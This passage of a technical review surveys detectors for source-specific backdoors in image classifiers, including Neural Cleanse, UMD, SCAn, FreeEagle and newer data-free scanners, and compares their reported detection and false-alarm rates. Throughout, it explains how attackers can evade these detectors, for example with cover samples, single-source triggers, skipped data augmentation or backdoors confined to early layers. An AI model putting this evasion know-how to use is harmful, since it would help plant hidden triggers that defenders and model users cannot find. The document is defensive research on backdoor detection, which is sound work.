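The most informative comparison in the study is between the two chessboard groups. Neural Cleanse caught all 25 networks when the pattern had nine source classes, but only 4 of 25 when it had one. The number of source classes is the likely cause, because both groups used the same pattern at the same strength, the same network design and the same training settings, with a similar number of poisoned images (900 and 1,000). Without the nine-class group, the pattern itself could have explained the failures, since Neural Cleanse's designers expected a compact patch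 and its mask is a poor match for a faint pattern spread over the whole image.

The researchers made Neural Cleanse's task easier by requiring their default version to flip only 80 per cent of the images, where the original required more than 99 per cent. They also discarded labels for which the search never reached the required share, since these would have distorted the median. Reducing the requirement to 50 per cent did not improve the single-source scores, because one source class in ten supplies far fewer than half of the images in the search.

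Using the L2 norm helped more, catching 16 of the 25 single-source chessboard networks, but it also flagged 7 of the 25 clean networks. Changing the default version's threshold would not have solved the problem, because the highest anomaly indices of the clean networks overlapped with those of the single-source chessboard group.

The pair detector was also judged more strictly. Neural Cleanse only had to name the right target to succeed, while the pair detector had to name the right source too. On single-source chessboards, it reported a backdoor and the correct target in all 25 networks, but it failed in two because it named the wrong source, a class on which the trigger also worked.

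The test's score of 1.00 on clean networks is less conclusive than it looks, because there were only 25 of them. At the threshold of 0.05, a detector with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would flag one or two of the 25 on average, but it would flag none about 28 per cent of the time. The result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 11 per cent. There was some sign that the test was cautious on these networks, since the main version still raised no false alarms when the threshold was raised to 0.2. A variant that measured size with the L1 norm flagged two of the 25 at that threshold.

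A further experiment shows how much detection depends on leaving the largest values out of the fit. When the researchers fitted the Gamma curve to all 90 reciprocals, detection fell to 0.48 for four pixels, 0.44 for the single-source chessboard and 0.52 for the chessboard with nine sources. The backdoored pairs had the same small perturbations as before, but their large reciprocals were now included in the fit. This stretched the tail of the curve and made the largest value look less surprising. Clean networks still passed every time, so testing this version only on clean networks would not have revealed the problem.

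All the single-source backdoors in this study had automobiles as the source class, and the target that Xiang and colleagues describe for them is trucks, which look similar. Even without a backdoor, a small perturbation might more easily make a network mistake one class for another when the two are similar. The detector raised no alarm on clean networks with the same two classes, so similarity alone doesn't explain the detections, but the study can't show how well the detector would work on less similar classes.

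### One, three or nine source classes

Neural Cleanse and the pair detector differ in the number of classes in each search, how they represent the trigger, and their rules for identifying outliers. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *L-RED*, made a cleaner comparison by building a per-label detector that uses the same additive perturbations as the pair detector and a similar p-value, but assumes that every class except the target is a source. They tested it on 30 CIFAR-10 networks, ten each with one, three and nine source classes.

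This detector caught 2 of 10 networks backdoored with a global pattern when there was one source class, 8 when there were three and all 10 when there were nine. When the pattern was four neighbouring pixels, it caught 2, 5 and 10 respectively. It raised no false alarms on ten clean networks. Since the detector was the same throughout, these results support the explanation from the chessboard groups. They also show that a per-label search fails gradually, becoming less reliable as the real source classes make up a smaller share of those it assumes.

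The pair detector did badly in the same study. It caught 5, 9 and 7 out of ten backdoored networks with a global pattern but only 2, 3 and 3 with the local pattern, and it flagged 3 of the 10 clean networks. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to having given it only eight images per class. The search had to find a perturbation that flipped 90 per cent of the images, which meant all eight. A small perturbation can do that by exploiting peculiarities of those eight images, even if it would fail on most others in the class. Clean pairs then have small perturbation norms too, so the backdoored pair no longer stands out.

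The detector did better with small samples in their earlier paper, where it found over 80 per cent of four-pixel backdoors with ten images per class and its performance levelled off above 25. But the networks and triggers were different, and *L-RED* was presenting a successor by the same researchers, so neither figure is a reliable guide to the minimum number of images needed. A defender with only a few images per class should still not count on the detection rates from the larger test.

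The successor shows that a scanner can drop the assumption about source classes without searching every pair. It runs one search per target over images from all the other classes, but gives each class s a weight w_s. If q_s(v) is the share of class s that perturbation v sends to the target, the search looks for the smallest v that satisfies

Σ w_s · q_s(v) ≥ π, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1

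This is the same as the per-label search when all classes have equal weight, and it becomes a search for a single pair when one class has all the weight. The algorithm starts with equal weights and gradually shifts them towards the classes that flip most easily. The shift is gradual because a class that is not a source can flip most easily in the early steps, and committing to that class would leave the search with a large perturbation for a clean pair.

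With eight images per class, the weighted search caught all 60 backdoored networks and passed all ten clean ones. With two images per class, it caught 56 and raised one false alarm. It needs so few because each search pools images from nine classes. These results somewhat qualify the case for testing every pair, because the essential change is to stop requiring one pattern to work on every class. A full pair scan is the most direct way to do that. But the test used only faint triggers and no cover samples, so it is weak evidence about backdoors that attackers have deliberately confined to certain source classes.

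### The pair detector in 2025

In 2020, Xiang and colleagues suggested that future attackers might use cover samples to restrict a trigger more tightly. Two members of the team returned to this idea in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. To make detection as hard as possible, they poisoned only enough data to reach an attack success rate of about 90 per cent. On CIFAR-10, they trained ten networks for each attack and ran each detector five times per network. The pair detector used 100 clean images per class, and Neural Cleanse used ten per class. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each detector reported a backdoor and identified the right target. Every attack had one source class.

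| Trigger | Pair detector | Pair detector, cover samples added | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse, cover samples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint chessboard | 100 | 90 | 70 | 42 |
| One altered pixel | 100 | 84 | 78 | 10 |
| Small patch, blended in faintly | 90 | 78 | 60 | 48 |
| Small solid patch | 10 | 12 | 94 | 48 |

The table's results for the three faint triggers strengthen the case for testing pairs. Cover samples lowered the pair detector's scores by 10 to 16 points, but it still found most of the backdoors and scored much higher than Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse did better on single-source backdoors here than in the 2020 test, probably because these triggers also worked on many images outside their source class. Its scores fell on all four triggers when cover samples made the triggers less effective on those images.

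The solid patch reverses the order. It replaces pixels instead of adding to them, so the change depends on the original image, and no single additive perturbation reproduces it. Neural Cleanse's mask represents exactly this operation. For such a trigger, correctly modeling how the pattern enters the image mattered more than searching the right classes.

The results on clean networks are the more serious problem. The pair detector raised false alarms in 38 per cent of runs, whereas the 2020 study had found none. The two studies used different network designs, and ten clean networks is a small sample, so the true rate is uncertain. A lack of images might have explained the false alarms in *L-RED*, but it can't explain these. A test with a threshold of 0.05 should raise false alarms about 5 per cent of the time, so the much higher rate suggests that the Gamma curve did not fit the clean pairs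 of these networks.

False alarms alone could not produce the high detection rates, because an alarm raised by chance would usually identify the wrong target. But they make each alarm less useful to a buyer. If one network in a hundred had a backdoor and the detector always caught it, a false-alarm rate of 38 per cent would mean about 38 false alarms for each real one.

The pair detector's performance also varied between datasets. In a 43-label traffic-sign test with seven source classes and ten images per class, it passed clean networks in only 42 per cent of runs and caught between 18 and 56 per cent of the backdoors, depending on the trigger and whether there were cover samples. On a 40-class set of photographs with the same number of sources and images, it raised no false alarms and caught between 32 and 100 per cent. Its perfect results from 2020 therefore don't generalise to other networks,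 although its advantage on faint single-source triggers has been sustained on CIFAR-10.

### Backdoors that a pair search can miss

Xiang and colleagues partly solved the problem with patches. Their generalised detector adds the perturbation inside the network, to the output of its first layer of image filters, so the defender doesn't need to know how the trigger alters the pixels. It detected 88 per cent of the four-pixel backdoors and all the chessboard ones, again without false alarms. It also worked against patches that replace pixels, where the original version failed. The 2025 scores for patches come from the version that perturbs pixels.

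A large visible trigger, such as a pair of glasses or a tennis ball, may have a far greater norm than the perturbations that clean pairs require. In that case, its size gives no reason to expect an outlier. The researchers excluded such triggers from this detector and developed a separate one for them in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set*.

The statistical test assumes a single target class. Suppose a ten-label network has two targets, each with all nine other classes as sources. The network then has 18 backdoored pairs, but the detector sets aside only nine. The other nine enter the fit as if they were clean. In the experiment that fitted all 90 reciprocals, including that many backdoored pairs lowered detection from 1.00 to 0.52. Even the attack that moves each class to the next one has ten backdoored pairs, one more than the detector sets aside. Each pair would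 still have a small trigger, so the search could find the triggers and the test could still miss the backdoor.

The test also needs a reasonable number of classes, though using pairs gives it more values to work with than the per-label index has. A three-label network has six pairs, and after setting two aside, the detector has four values from which to estimate a curve. With two labels, it has only one value left. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, concede that their earlier detector doesn't suit two-class problems, such as diagnosing whether a patient has a disease, and that it is less accurate when there are few classes.

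A pair scan sorts its clean images by class, so it depends on the trigger working for most images of at least one class. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* that a backdoor can instead depend on a feature shared across classes. A pair scan does not cover backdoors of this kind.

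## The case for evidence beyond a single trigger's size

A pair scan of a ten-label network produces 90 trigger sizes and flags the network if the smallest is unusually small. Some researchers think this is too weak a basis for flagging a network, because clean networks can also contain pairs of classes with very small triggers. They look for evidence that should be rarer in a clean network, such as a single trigger that works on several unrelated pairs, or a class whose images fall into two distinct groups.

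In *UMD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) found that trigger size alone can fail to distinguish clean networks from backdoored ones. They inverted a trigger for every class pair in ten clean CIFAR-10 networks and applied an outlier rule to the sizes, with a threshold meant to raise false alarms 5 per cent of the time. The rule flagged all ten networks, even when the researchers raised the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 per cent. It also flagged all 40 backdoored networks in the same experiment. A higher threshold might separate the two kinds of network, but the researchers point out that a defender would not know in advance where to set it.

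The pair detector's Gamma test was less crude than that rule and did better in the same study. But it still wrongly flagged three of ten clean networks on CIFAR-10, eight of ten on the GTSRB traffic signs and two of ten on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten easily distinguished classes.

### Whether one trigger works on several pairs

UMD, the detector that Xiang, Xiong and Li propose instead, needs the network's weights and a few clean images per class, 10 to search for faint perturbations and 20 to search for patches. It doesn't need training data, triggered images or clean networks for comparison. It covers any backdoor in which a single trigger sends each source class to a target the attacker chooses, whether the sources share one target or each has its own. The defender doesn't have to know how many source classes there are.

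UMD begins like any pair scan, by inverting a trigger for each source-target pair. It then tries each trigger on the other pairs. If δ_a is the trigger inverted for pair a, its transferability to pair b is

T(a, b) = the share of clean images from b's source class that receive b's target label when they carry δ_a

The value can differ between the two directions, so a ten-label network with 90 pairs has 90 × 89 = 8,010 of them.

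When a source-specific backdoor covers several pairs of source and target classes, all the pairs share the attacker's trigger. A pattern that resembles this trigger should work on all of them, even if the search that found it used only one. If a natural trigger makes a model classify deer as horses because the two look alike, there is no similar reason to expect it to make the model classify birds as ships.

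The paper's theorem makes this precise for an ideal case. Among the triggers that work as well as possible on one pair, those that transfer best to the rest of a group of pairs are exactly the ones that also work as well as possible on the whole group. If every pair in the group belongs to a perfectly successful backdoor, the attacker's trigger meets this condition. Transferability from one backdoored pair to another is then at least as high as from a backdoored pair to a clean one.

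The theorem's "at least as high" allows the two to be equal, and its guarantee assumes that inversion recovers a trigger that works as broadly as the attacker's. Real inversion looks for the smallest pattern that moves one class to another, and such a pattern can work perfectly on its own pair but transfer badly. The theorem is a good reason to measure transferability, but only experiments can show whether transferability separates backdoored pairs from clean ones.

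### Finding the pairs that belong together

In this invented example, a trigger makes the model classify cats and dogs as trucks and birds as ships. Deer and horses look alike but are not part of the backdoor. The table shows how often the trigger inverted for each row's pair works on each column's pair.

| Trigger inverted for | cat → truck | dog → truck | bird → ship | deer → horse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
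| cat → truck | – | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| dog → truck | 0.9 | – | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| bird → ship | 0.8 | 0.8 | – | 0.1 |
| deer → horse | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | – |

The deer-to-horse trigger may be as small as the other three, so a comparison of sizes could flag it. Its row shows that it hardly works on classes other than deer.

UMD scores a group of pairs by its cohesion minus its spill-over. To get the cohesion, it averages each member's transferability to and from the other members and takes the lowest of these averages. To get the spill-over, it averages the members' transferability to each pair outside the group and takes the highest. In symbols, the score of a group A is

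H(A) = min over a in A of the mean of T(a, a′) and T(a′, a) − max over b outside A of the mean of T(a, b)

where the means run over the members of the group. No two members may have the same source class, because a network can't give the same triggered image two labels.

The group of cat → truck and dog → truck has a cohesion of 0.90, but its triggers also work on 80 per cent of birds, so its spill-over is 0.80 and its score is only 0.10. Adding bird → ship lowers the cohesion to 0.80 and the spill-over to 0.07, which gives a score of 0.73. Adding deer → horse as well would cut the cohesion to 0.07. The highest-scoring group therefore contains exactly the three backdoored pairs, whereas UMD would have left out bird → ship if it maximised cohesion alone.

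There are too many possible groups to score them all. UMD starts from a couple of pairs with high transferability, repeatedly adds whichever pair gives the best score, and keeps the best group it finds. It repeats this from five starting points to reduce the risk of settling on a poor group.

### Judging the whole group

Some group will have the highest score even in a clean network, so UMD returns to trigger size for its verdict. It takes the reciprocal of each size, as the pair detector does, so that small triggers give large values. If z is the size of the trigger for a pair, the anomaly score is

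r = (median of 1/z inside the group − median of 1/z outside it) / (1.4826 × MAD of 1/z outside it)

This resembles Neural Cleanse's anomaly index, with two changes. The median and MAD that define "normal" come only from pairs outside the group, so backdoored pairs inside it can't distort them. The verdict depends on the group's median trigger size. If a clean network's group contained deer → horse, which has a small trigger, and two pairs with ordinary triggers, the median would still be ordinary.

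UMD's threshold rises with the number of pairs outside the group. For N such pairs, it is the value that the largest of N independent standard normal draws has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. This is about 3.2 for a ten-label network and 4.0 for a 43-label one.

Grouping was essential. Xiang and colleagues also tried a simpler version that flagged pairs by size and then checked whether each one had high transferability with some other pair. It flagged six of the ten clean CIFAR-10 networks, while the full method flagged one. Each network has thousands of transferability values, and some will be high by chance, so a single high value is weak evidence of a backdoor.

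UMD also works better with fewer images, which is unusual for a detector. A trigger that must work on many images of a class tends to pick up features of the target class, and these can transfer between clean pairs with the same target. The pair detector, by contrast, did badly with only eight images per class. The researchers suggest starting with 15 or more images per class and halving that number if too many transferability values are high.

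### UMD's results

The main test used 280 backdoored networks. The trigger was either a faint X across the whole image or a small patch with random colours and position. In some networks, every class had the same target. In others, the attack used a set number of randomly chosen source-target pairs, or gave every class its own randomly chosen target. Each attack succeeded on at least 78 per cent of triggered source images.

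The table gives the percentage of backdoored networks that each method detected. K-Arm, the scanner by Shen and colleagues, did best of the five competing methods on every dataset. "Few", "some" and "many" mean 2, 5 and 8 pairs on CIFAR-10; 20, 30 and 40 on GTSRB; and 3, 5 and 8 on Imagenette.

| Dataset and method | All to one target | Few pairs | Some pairs | Many pairs | All to random targets | Average |
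|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, UMD | 90 | 90 | 95 | 85 | 95 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, K-Arm | 100 | 90 | 70 | 65 | 45 | 74 |
| GTSRB, UMD | 95 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 100 | 91 |
| GTSRB, K-Arm | 100 | 95 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 87 |
| Imagenette, UMD | 90 | 75 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 85 |
| Imagenette, K-Arm | 90 | 60 | 65 | 90 | 80 | 77 |

UMD's reported gains of 17, 4 and 8 percentage points come from the averages. Neural Cleanse averaged between 30 and 42 per cent on the three datasets, and the pair detector averaged between 27 and 51 per cent.

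The researchers chose K-Arm's thresholds using networks they knew to be clean or backdoored, because K-Arm has no rule for setting them. UMD did not have this help, which makes its lead more impressive, but the two methods were not held to the same false alarm rate. K-Arm's thresholds kept its overall rate at 5 per cent, while UMD flagged one of ten clean networks on CIFAR-10, one of ten on GTSRB and two of ten on Imagenette. UMD's lead on GTSRB is 4 networks out of 100, which could easily be chance.

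UMD's advantage comes mostly from attacks with several targets, which K-Arm was not designed to detect. When all classes had the same target, K-Arm matched or beat UMD on every dataset. The main test is therefore good evidence for UMD against varied assignments of sources to targets, but weaker evidence for UMD against the source-specific backdoor with one target. The test has no setting in which a few source classes share a target, and the researchers don't report using cover samples.

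When UMD detected a backdoor, it usually also identified most of the pairs involved, on average 88 to 100 per cent of them on CIFAR-10, 72 to 90 per cent on GTSRB and 65 to 96 per cent on Imagenette. That was enough to repair the CIFAR-10 networks with several targets. The researchers put each inverted trigger on clean images, kept the correct labels and retrained the network on them. The average attack success rate fell from around 90 per cent to no more than 11.2 per cent, while ordinary accuracy fell by up to 1.8 percentage points.

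### A backdoor with only one pair

A backdoor with one source and one target is difficult for UMD because transferability is only meaningful with at least two pairs. UMD always puts at least two pairs in its group. When only one pair is backdoored, the theorem doesn't establish which clean pair should join it, or that the backdoored pair will be in the group at all.

UMD nevertheless detected eight of ten such backdoors on CIFAR-10. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to "collateral damage", meaning that the triggers also worked on classes the attacker had not chosen. In some cases, the trigger caused more than 80 per cent of another class to be classified as the target. This in effect created more backdoored pairs for UMD to group together.

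Those eight detections are therefore little evidence of how UMD handles a well-confined trigger. An attacker who used cover samples with a single source class would remove the extra pairs that UMD relied on. Cover samples should harm UMD less with several source classes, because the true pairs would still share a trigger and the trigger's failure elsewhere would lower the group's spill-over. The paper doesn't test either prediction directly.

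The researchers call the single-pair attack adaptive, and they tried three other attacks on CIFAR-10 that they also call adaptive. UMD detected all ten networks with a trigger that varies from image to image. After the researchers extended it to look for five groups, it also detected all ten networks with three separate backdoors, each with its own trigger and target. The extended version correctly identified 28 of the 30 triggers and wrongly reported two other groups. UMD did worst against attacks that poison images without changing their labels, detecting six of ten networks. In another test, with a trigger blended into the whole image, it detected nine of ten networks for each of four assignments of sources to targets.

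None of these existing attacks was designed to defeat UMD, and none trained a network to keep transferability low between its backdoored pairs. The results show that UMD can handle several kinds of trigger, but not how well it would work against an attacker who knew its method. UMD also still inverts a trigger for every pair, so it doesn't avoid the computation that a pair scan requires.

### Two groups of images in one class

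Tang and colleagues built SCAn, a detector that works without trigger inversion. It examines the representations of images that share a label or predicted class. Poisoning leaves the target class with two kinds of image, genuine and triggered, that differ in content.

SCAn models the representation r of an image in class t as

r = μ_t + ε

Here μ_t is the class's identity, which is the same for all its images, and ε is the variation between them. In face recognition, μ_t reflects whose face it is, and ε reflects things like pose and expression. The detector relies on the assumption that ε follows the same distribution in every class. For example, different people smile in much the same way. This lets the detector learn normal variation from other classes and apply it to the class under suspicion.

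The representations of a clean class scatter around a single centre, but those of the target class scatter around two, μ₁ for genuine images and μ₂ for triggered ones. The two groups can overlap heavily in a two-dimensional plot, as they did under TaCT, Tang and colleagues' own source-specific attack. But knowing how much representations normally vary in every direction can still reveal that the class contains two groups.

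SCAn estimates this variation from a small set of clean images. For each class, it then divides the images into two groups at random, estimates a centre for each and reassigns images according to which side of a dividing plane they fall on. It repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. Finally, it uses a likelihood-ratio test to compare how well one centre and two centres explain the images. Under the model, the test statistic simplifies to

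J = Σ [d(r, μ)² − d(r, μ_j)²]

The sum runs over the images in the class, μ is the single centre, and μ_j is the centre of the group that contains the image. The distance d accounts for the normal variation, so a given difference counts for more in a direction where images vary little.

If each centre is the average of its images, J has a simple form. For n images, of which a fraction p are triggered, with centres a distance D apart,

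J = n · p(1 − p) · D²

In an invented class of 1,000 images, 100 of them triggered, with D equal to 6, J is 3,240. But two centres fit any class better than one. Cutting a clean class of 1,000 normally distributed images through the middle gives a J of about 640, although the two halves aren't meaningful groups. SCAn therefore can't treat every positive J as suspicious. It standardises the values, compares each class with the median of all classes, again using the MAD, and flags any class whose score exceeds e², or about 7.4.

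Like Neural Cleanse, SCAn looks for an outlying class, but the quantity it compares does not depend on how well a trigger works on other classes. Against TaCT, with the threshold set to catch 95 per cent of infected classes, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15 per cent of normal classes on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged more than 90 per cent on both. ABS, which looks for individual neurons that a trigger strongly activates, wrongly flagged 64.3 per cent on CIFAR-10.

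Tang and colleagues also tested SCAn on ImageNet photographs and a large collection of faces, using four triggers on each. The target class's score was far above the others every time. This gives some support to the shared-variation assumption, which is less plausible for a dataset containing both fish and dogs than for faces or traffic signs. SCAn began to miss some infected classes when an attacker planted eight or more triggers with different targets and SCAn had clean images equal to only 1 per cent of the training set. More clean images solved this as long as fewer than half the classes were targets.

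### Why SCAn does not replace a model scan

SCAn can only find a second group of images if some of the images it examines carry the trigger. Tang and colleagues obtained these images either from the poisoned training set or by monitoring the images arriving at a network already in use. In both cases, the defender also needs some clean images to estimate the normal variation.

Given only a finished network and clean images, SCAn would find one group in every class, whether or not the network had a backdoor. Monitoring a network in use does not solve this, because the defender has to deploy the network before knowing whether it is safe. The researchers estimate that SCAn needs about 50 triggered images before it can reliably recognise more, because the formula for J gives a low value when there are few of them. In the invented class, ten triggered images among 1,000 would give a J of about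 356, less than the 640 from a meaningless cut.

Fifty attempts is far more than an attacker needs if using the trigger once is enough. SCAn is better suited to a company that trains its own networks on data from outside suppliers. It shows that a source-specific backdoor can leave strong evidence in the data even when the per-label scan finds nothing in the network, but it can't find that evidence from the network alone.

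### Looking for a favoured label without images

FreeEagle, by contrast, uses no images and requires only the network's weights. It is intended for operators of model-sharing sites, who often receive networks without test data and may be unable to collect their own, for instance when a network diagnoses a rare disease.

The detector in *FreeEagle* cuts the network at an intermediate layer. The earlier layers extract features from the image, and the later layers turn those features into a label. For a source-specific backdoor to work, the later layers must let the trigger's features override those of the source class. *FreeEagle* argues that this leaves a slight bias even without the trigger: typical features of the source class give the target label a higher probability than other wrong labels. The difference may be as small as one in a hundred for the target label versus one in a hundred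 thousand for the others.

To measure this bias without images, FreeEagle generates typical features for each class. It starts from random numbers at the cut and adjusts them until the later layers confidently assign the class, with a penalty on large values. It does this twice for each class and averages the results. Then it records the probabilities that the later layers assign to every other label when given these features.

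The result is a square table with a row for the class that supplied the features and a column for each label. FreeEagle sets the diagonal to zero and averages each column. Its initial anomaly score is

M = (largest column average − Q3) / (Q3 − Q1)

where Q1 and Q3 are the first and third quartiles of the column averages. A high M means that one label receives unusually high probabilities from other classes, as the target of a backdoor should.

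A single non-source class can hide the backdoor from Neural Cleanse, but not from an average over all the source classes, because one high value can dominate the average. Suppose a 43-label network gives the target a probability of 0.01 for the source class's features and 0.00001 for those of every other class. The target's column average is then about 25 times that of a column with 0.00001 throughout.

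When some classes look alike, a weak backdoor can lower M instead of raising it. In a clean network, cat may already have a high column average because cats resemble dogs. A weak backdoor can then add a second high column, which widens the normal range and makes the largest value stand out less. FreeEagle therefore measures how far M is above or below its typical value in clean networks, which it sets at 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale ones.

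The table gives the percentage of backdoored networks it detected, at a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent. In the same tests, Neural Cleanse caught between 0 and 33 per cent of source-specific patch and blended backdoors.

| Dataset | Patch, universal | Patch, source-specific | Blended, universal | Blended, source-specific | Filter, universal | Filter, source-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
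| GTSRB (43 labels) | 99 | 89 | 99 | 76 | 100 | 84 |
| ImageNet subset (20 labels) | 99 | 74 | 86 | 73 | 99 | 78 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 98 | 71 | 73 | 72 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST (10 labels) | 97 | 78 | 81 | 70 | 79 | 72 |

These tests are relevant to source-specific backdoors because each network had one source class and one target class. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the researchers trained two networks for each kind of trigger and each of the 90 possible pairs, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of classes. FreeEagle still missed between 11 and 30 per cent of the source-specific backdoors, so a network it labels clean may still have one.

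A defender also doesn't know which kind of attack to expect. When the researchers pooled all their networks and used a single threshold, FreeEagle detected 65 per cent of the backdoored ones with a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent, while Neural Cleanse detected 28 per cent. FreeEagle needs no images, but the researchers set its threshold using networks they already knew to be clean or backdoored. A defender would need a similar collection, or a threshold from someone who had one.

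### Where FreeEagle is weak

FreeEagle works less well on networks with few classes because it looks for an outlier among the column averages, and ten averages define a normal range less clearly than 43. For two-class networks, the FreeEagle paper suggests using the gap between the highest and lowest averages, but leaves this to future work. It also argues that a defender whose network has few classes can more easily collect images and use a different detector.

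A second weakness is that detection suffers when the attacker trains without data augmentation, most of all for source-specific backdoors. Augmentation means varying the training pictures, for example by cropping them or changing their contrast. The researchers reply that skipping it makes the network less accurate and the trigger less dependable. That is plausible, but an attacker may still want a backdoor that works less often, and the researchers don't say how much worse detection would get.

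They also tested two attacks designed to evade FreeEagle, but only with universal backdoors. One trained the network to be less confident about the target label, which reduced detection on GTSRB from 99 to 93 per cent. The other confined the backdoor to the layers before the cut, which reduced detection to 44 per cent but also reduced the attack success rate to around 5 per cent. It is an open question whether the same trade-off holds when the trigger has to work on only one class.

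### The data-free detectors of 2026

Two papers from May 2026 report much higher accuracy without using any images. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, which examines only the weights and biases of the network's final layer. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HTell, which feeds random numbers into the last part of the network and checks whether one label receives too much of the probability. The two papers share some authors and some test networks.

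The idea behind both is that a backdoor changes how the final layer treats its target. The score for label i is w_i · f + b_i, where f is the image's representation, w_i is a list of weights and b_i is a constant called the bias. If a trigger shifts the representation by δ, the target t beats another label j when

(w_t − w_j) · f + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) > 0

Training can achieve this by strengthening the target's weights in the direction of δ or by raising its bias. DFBScanner computes up to 62 statistics from the weights and biases, combines them into a score for each class and compares the pattern with the average for clean networks. The same changes enlarge the range of representations that receive the target label, so random ones receive it more often, and HTell relies on this.

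On 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks, DFBScanner detected 97.17 per cent of the backdoors, with a false-alarm rate of 0.95 per cent and about a millisecond of computing per network. On a larger set, HTell detected 99.03 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 2.11 per cent and about 13 milliseconds per network. Both need clean and backdoored networks for calibration. DFBScanner used 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks, and HTell used 85 clean and 485 backdoored.

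Neither paper reports a test that clearly involves source-specific backdoors. DFBScanner's test networks contain universal backdoors with one target and backdoors that move every class to another label. HTell's also include backdoors planted without changing the labels of poisoned images. The closest test is HTell's on LOTUS, an attack that divides images into groups and gives each group a different trigger. HTell detected 43 of 44 such networks, but Yu and colleagues don't say whether they restricted the attack to chosen source classes. The accuracy of 97 to 99 per cent therefore can't be compared directly with FreeEagle's 70 to 89 per cent on source-specific backdoors.

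A source-specific backdoor may be harder for both detectors to find, because raising the target's bias favors the target for every image, including the cover samples, which must keep their correct labels. The earlier layers would therefore have to contribute more to the backdoor by producing a target-like representation only when the trigger and the source class appear together, and the final layer might then need little change. However, HTell detected all 44 networks with another attack, which was designed to make the representations of triggered and genuine images hard to separate. That kind of mixing, which Tang and colleagues also saw under TaCT, is evidently not enough by itself to evade HTell.

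The two papers also cast doubt on how well FreeEagle's results carry over to other networks. Yu and colleagues found that it detected only 37.92 per cent of their backdoored networks, with a false-alarm rate of 12.38 per cent, and the HTell study reports similar figures of 35.04 and 12.5 per cent. The test networks overlap, so these results amount to roughly one measurement, and both sets of researchers were promoting rival detectors. They did, however, adjust FreeEagle's thresholds for each dataset and network design. Their tests covered more designs and more elaborate triggers than *FreeEagle* did. They also poisoned 10 per cent of the training data, whereas *FreeEagle* used 20 per cent for universal backdoors and half of the source class's images for source-specific ones. Heavier poisoning may have left a clearer trace in the weights.

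## How far a trigger works outside its source classes

The argument that source-specific triggers defeat the per-label scan depends on the trigger having little effect on images of other classes. Attackers choose which classes to poison, but they have less control over which classes the trigger affects, because the network generalises from the poisoned images, often well beyond the source class. If the trigger also moves most other classes to the target, the target's norm may still be unusually small, and the scan may find it even if the attacker intended the trigger to be source-specific.

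### Poisoning one class affects many

Tang and colleagues measured this spillover on the GTSRB traffic signs. They stamped a box on 200 images per class, using one to ten classes, gave all the stamped images the same false label and added no cover samples. For comparison, they did the same with larger numbers of images from a single class. The table shows the share of triggered images across all classes that the model assigned the target label, averaged over five repetitions.

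| Poisoned images | All from one class | 200 from each of several classes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 54.6% | – |
| 400 | 56.7% | 69.6% (two classes) |
| 600 | 59.9% | 74.9% (three classes) |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 83.1% (five classes) |
| 2,000 | 67.1% | 95.8% (ten classes) |

The number of poisoned classes mattered more than the number of poisoned images. The trigger failed on a third of all images when 2,000 poisoned images came from one sign, but on about 4 per cent when they were spread over ten signs. Presumably, when the box appears on ten different signs, the network learns that the sign is irrelevant.

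The attack success rate does not show how far a trigger works outside its source classes, because it counts only triggered images from those classes. At least 98.6 per cent of these images received the target label in every setting, so the rate does not distinguish a trigger that works on about half of all images from one that works on nearly all of them.

An attacker who poisons a single class and adds no cover samples gets something between a source-specific backdoor and a universal one. A scanner may also detect it, because its success rate of 54.6 per cent is just past the point at which the target's norm fell below the first quartile in Tang and colleagues' test of five networks. However, falling below the first quartile is a lenient standard for an outlier.

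### What cover samples change

Tang and colleagues then varied the number of cover samples while keeping the mislabelled images, all from one class, at 2 per cent of the training set. With cover samples at 0.1 per cent of the training set (about 39 images), the non-source trigger rate was 12.1 per cent. It fell to 5.7 per cent with cover samples at 0.5 per cent and to 4.7 per cent with cover samples at 1 per cent. Almost all of the decrease had occurred by the time cover samples reached 0.6 per cent. Attack success stayed between 96.3 and 98.0 per cent throughout.

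Without cover samples, a model trained on a similar number of mislabelled images from one class had classified 60 to 63 per cent of triggered images as the target. Unlike the figures with cover samples, these include images from the source class, but leaving them out would lower the figures by only about a percentage point, because that class is a small part of a 43-class dataset. Most of the difference therefore comes from the cover samples, which are only a few dozen correctly labelled images.

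The per-label search pools images from every class except the target, so its difficulty depends on both rates. Suppose that K classes have equal numbers of images and that n of them are source classes. If A is the attack success rate and N the non-source trigger rate, the attacker's trigger moves this share of the pooled images:

[n · A + (K − 1 − n) · N] / (K − 1)

In a 43-class network with one source class, a trigger that works on 98 per cent of source-class images and 4.7 per cent of images from other classes sends about 7 per cent of images to the target label, averaged across classes. Tang and colleagues used the same proportions of mislabelled images and cover samples in the large test where Neural Cleanse flagged only 6.5 per cent of the true targets. The triggers in those networks probably worked about as rarely outside their source classes, which makes the test a fair measure of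 how well the scanner detects source-specific backdoors.

### Collateral damage

Xiang and colleagues found similar spillover in their 50 single-source CIFAR-10 networks, trained without cover samples. They added each network's trigger to 1,000 test images from each of the eight classes that were neither source nor target. Many of the networks assigned the target label to a large share of the images from at least one of these classes, an effect they called collateral damage.

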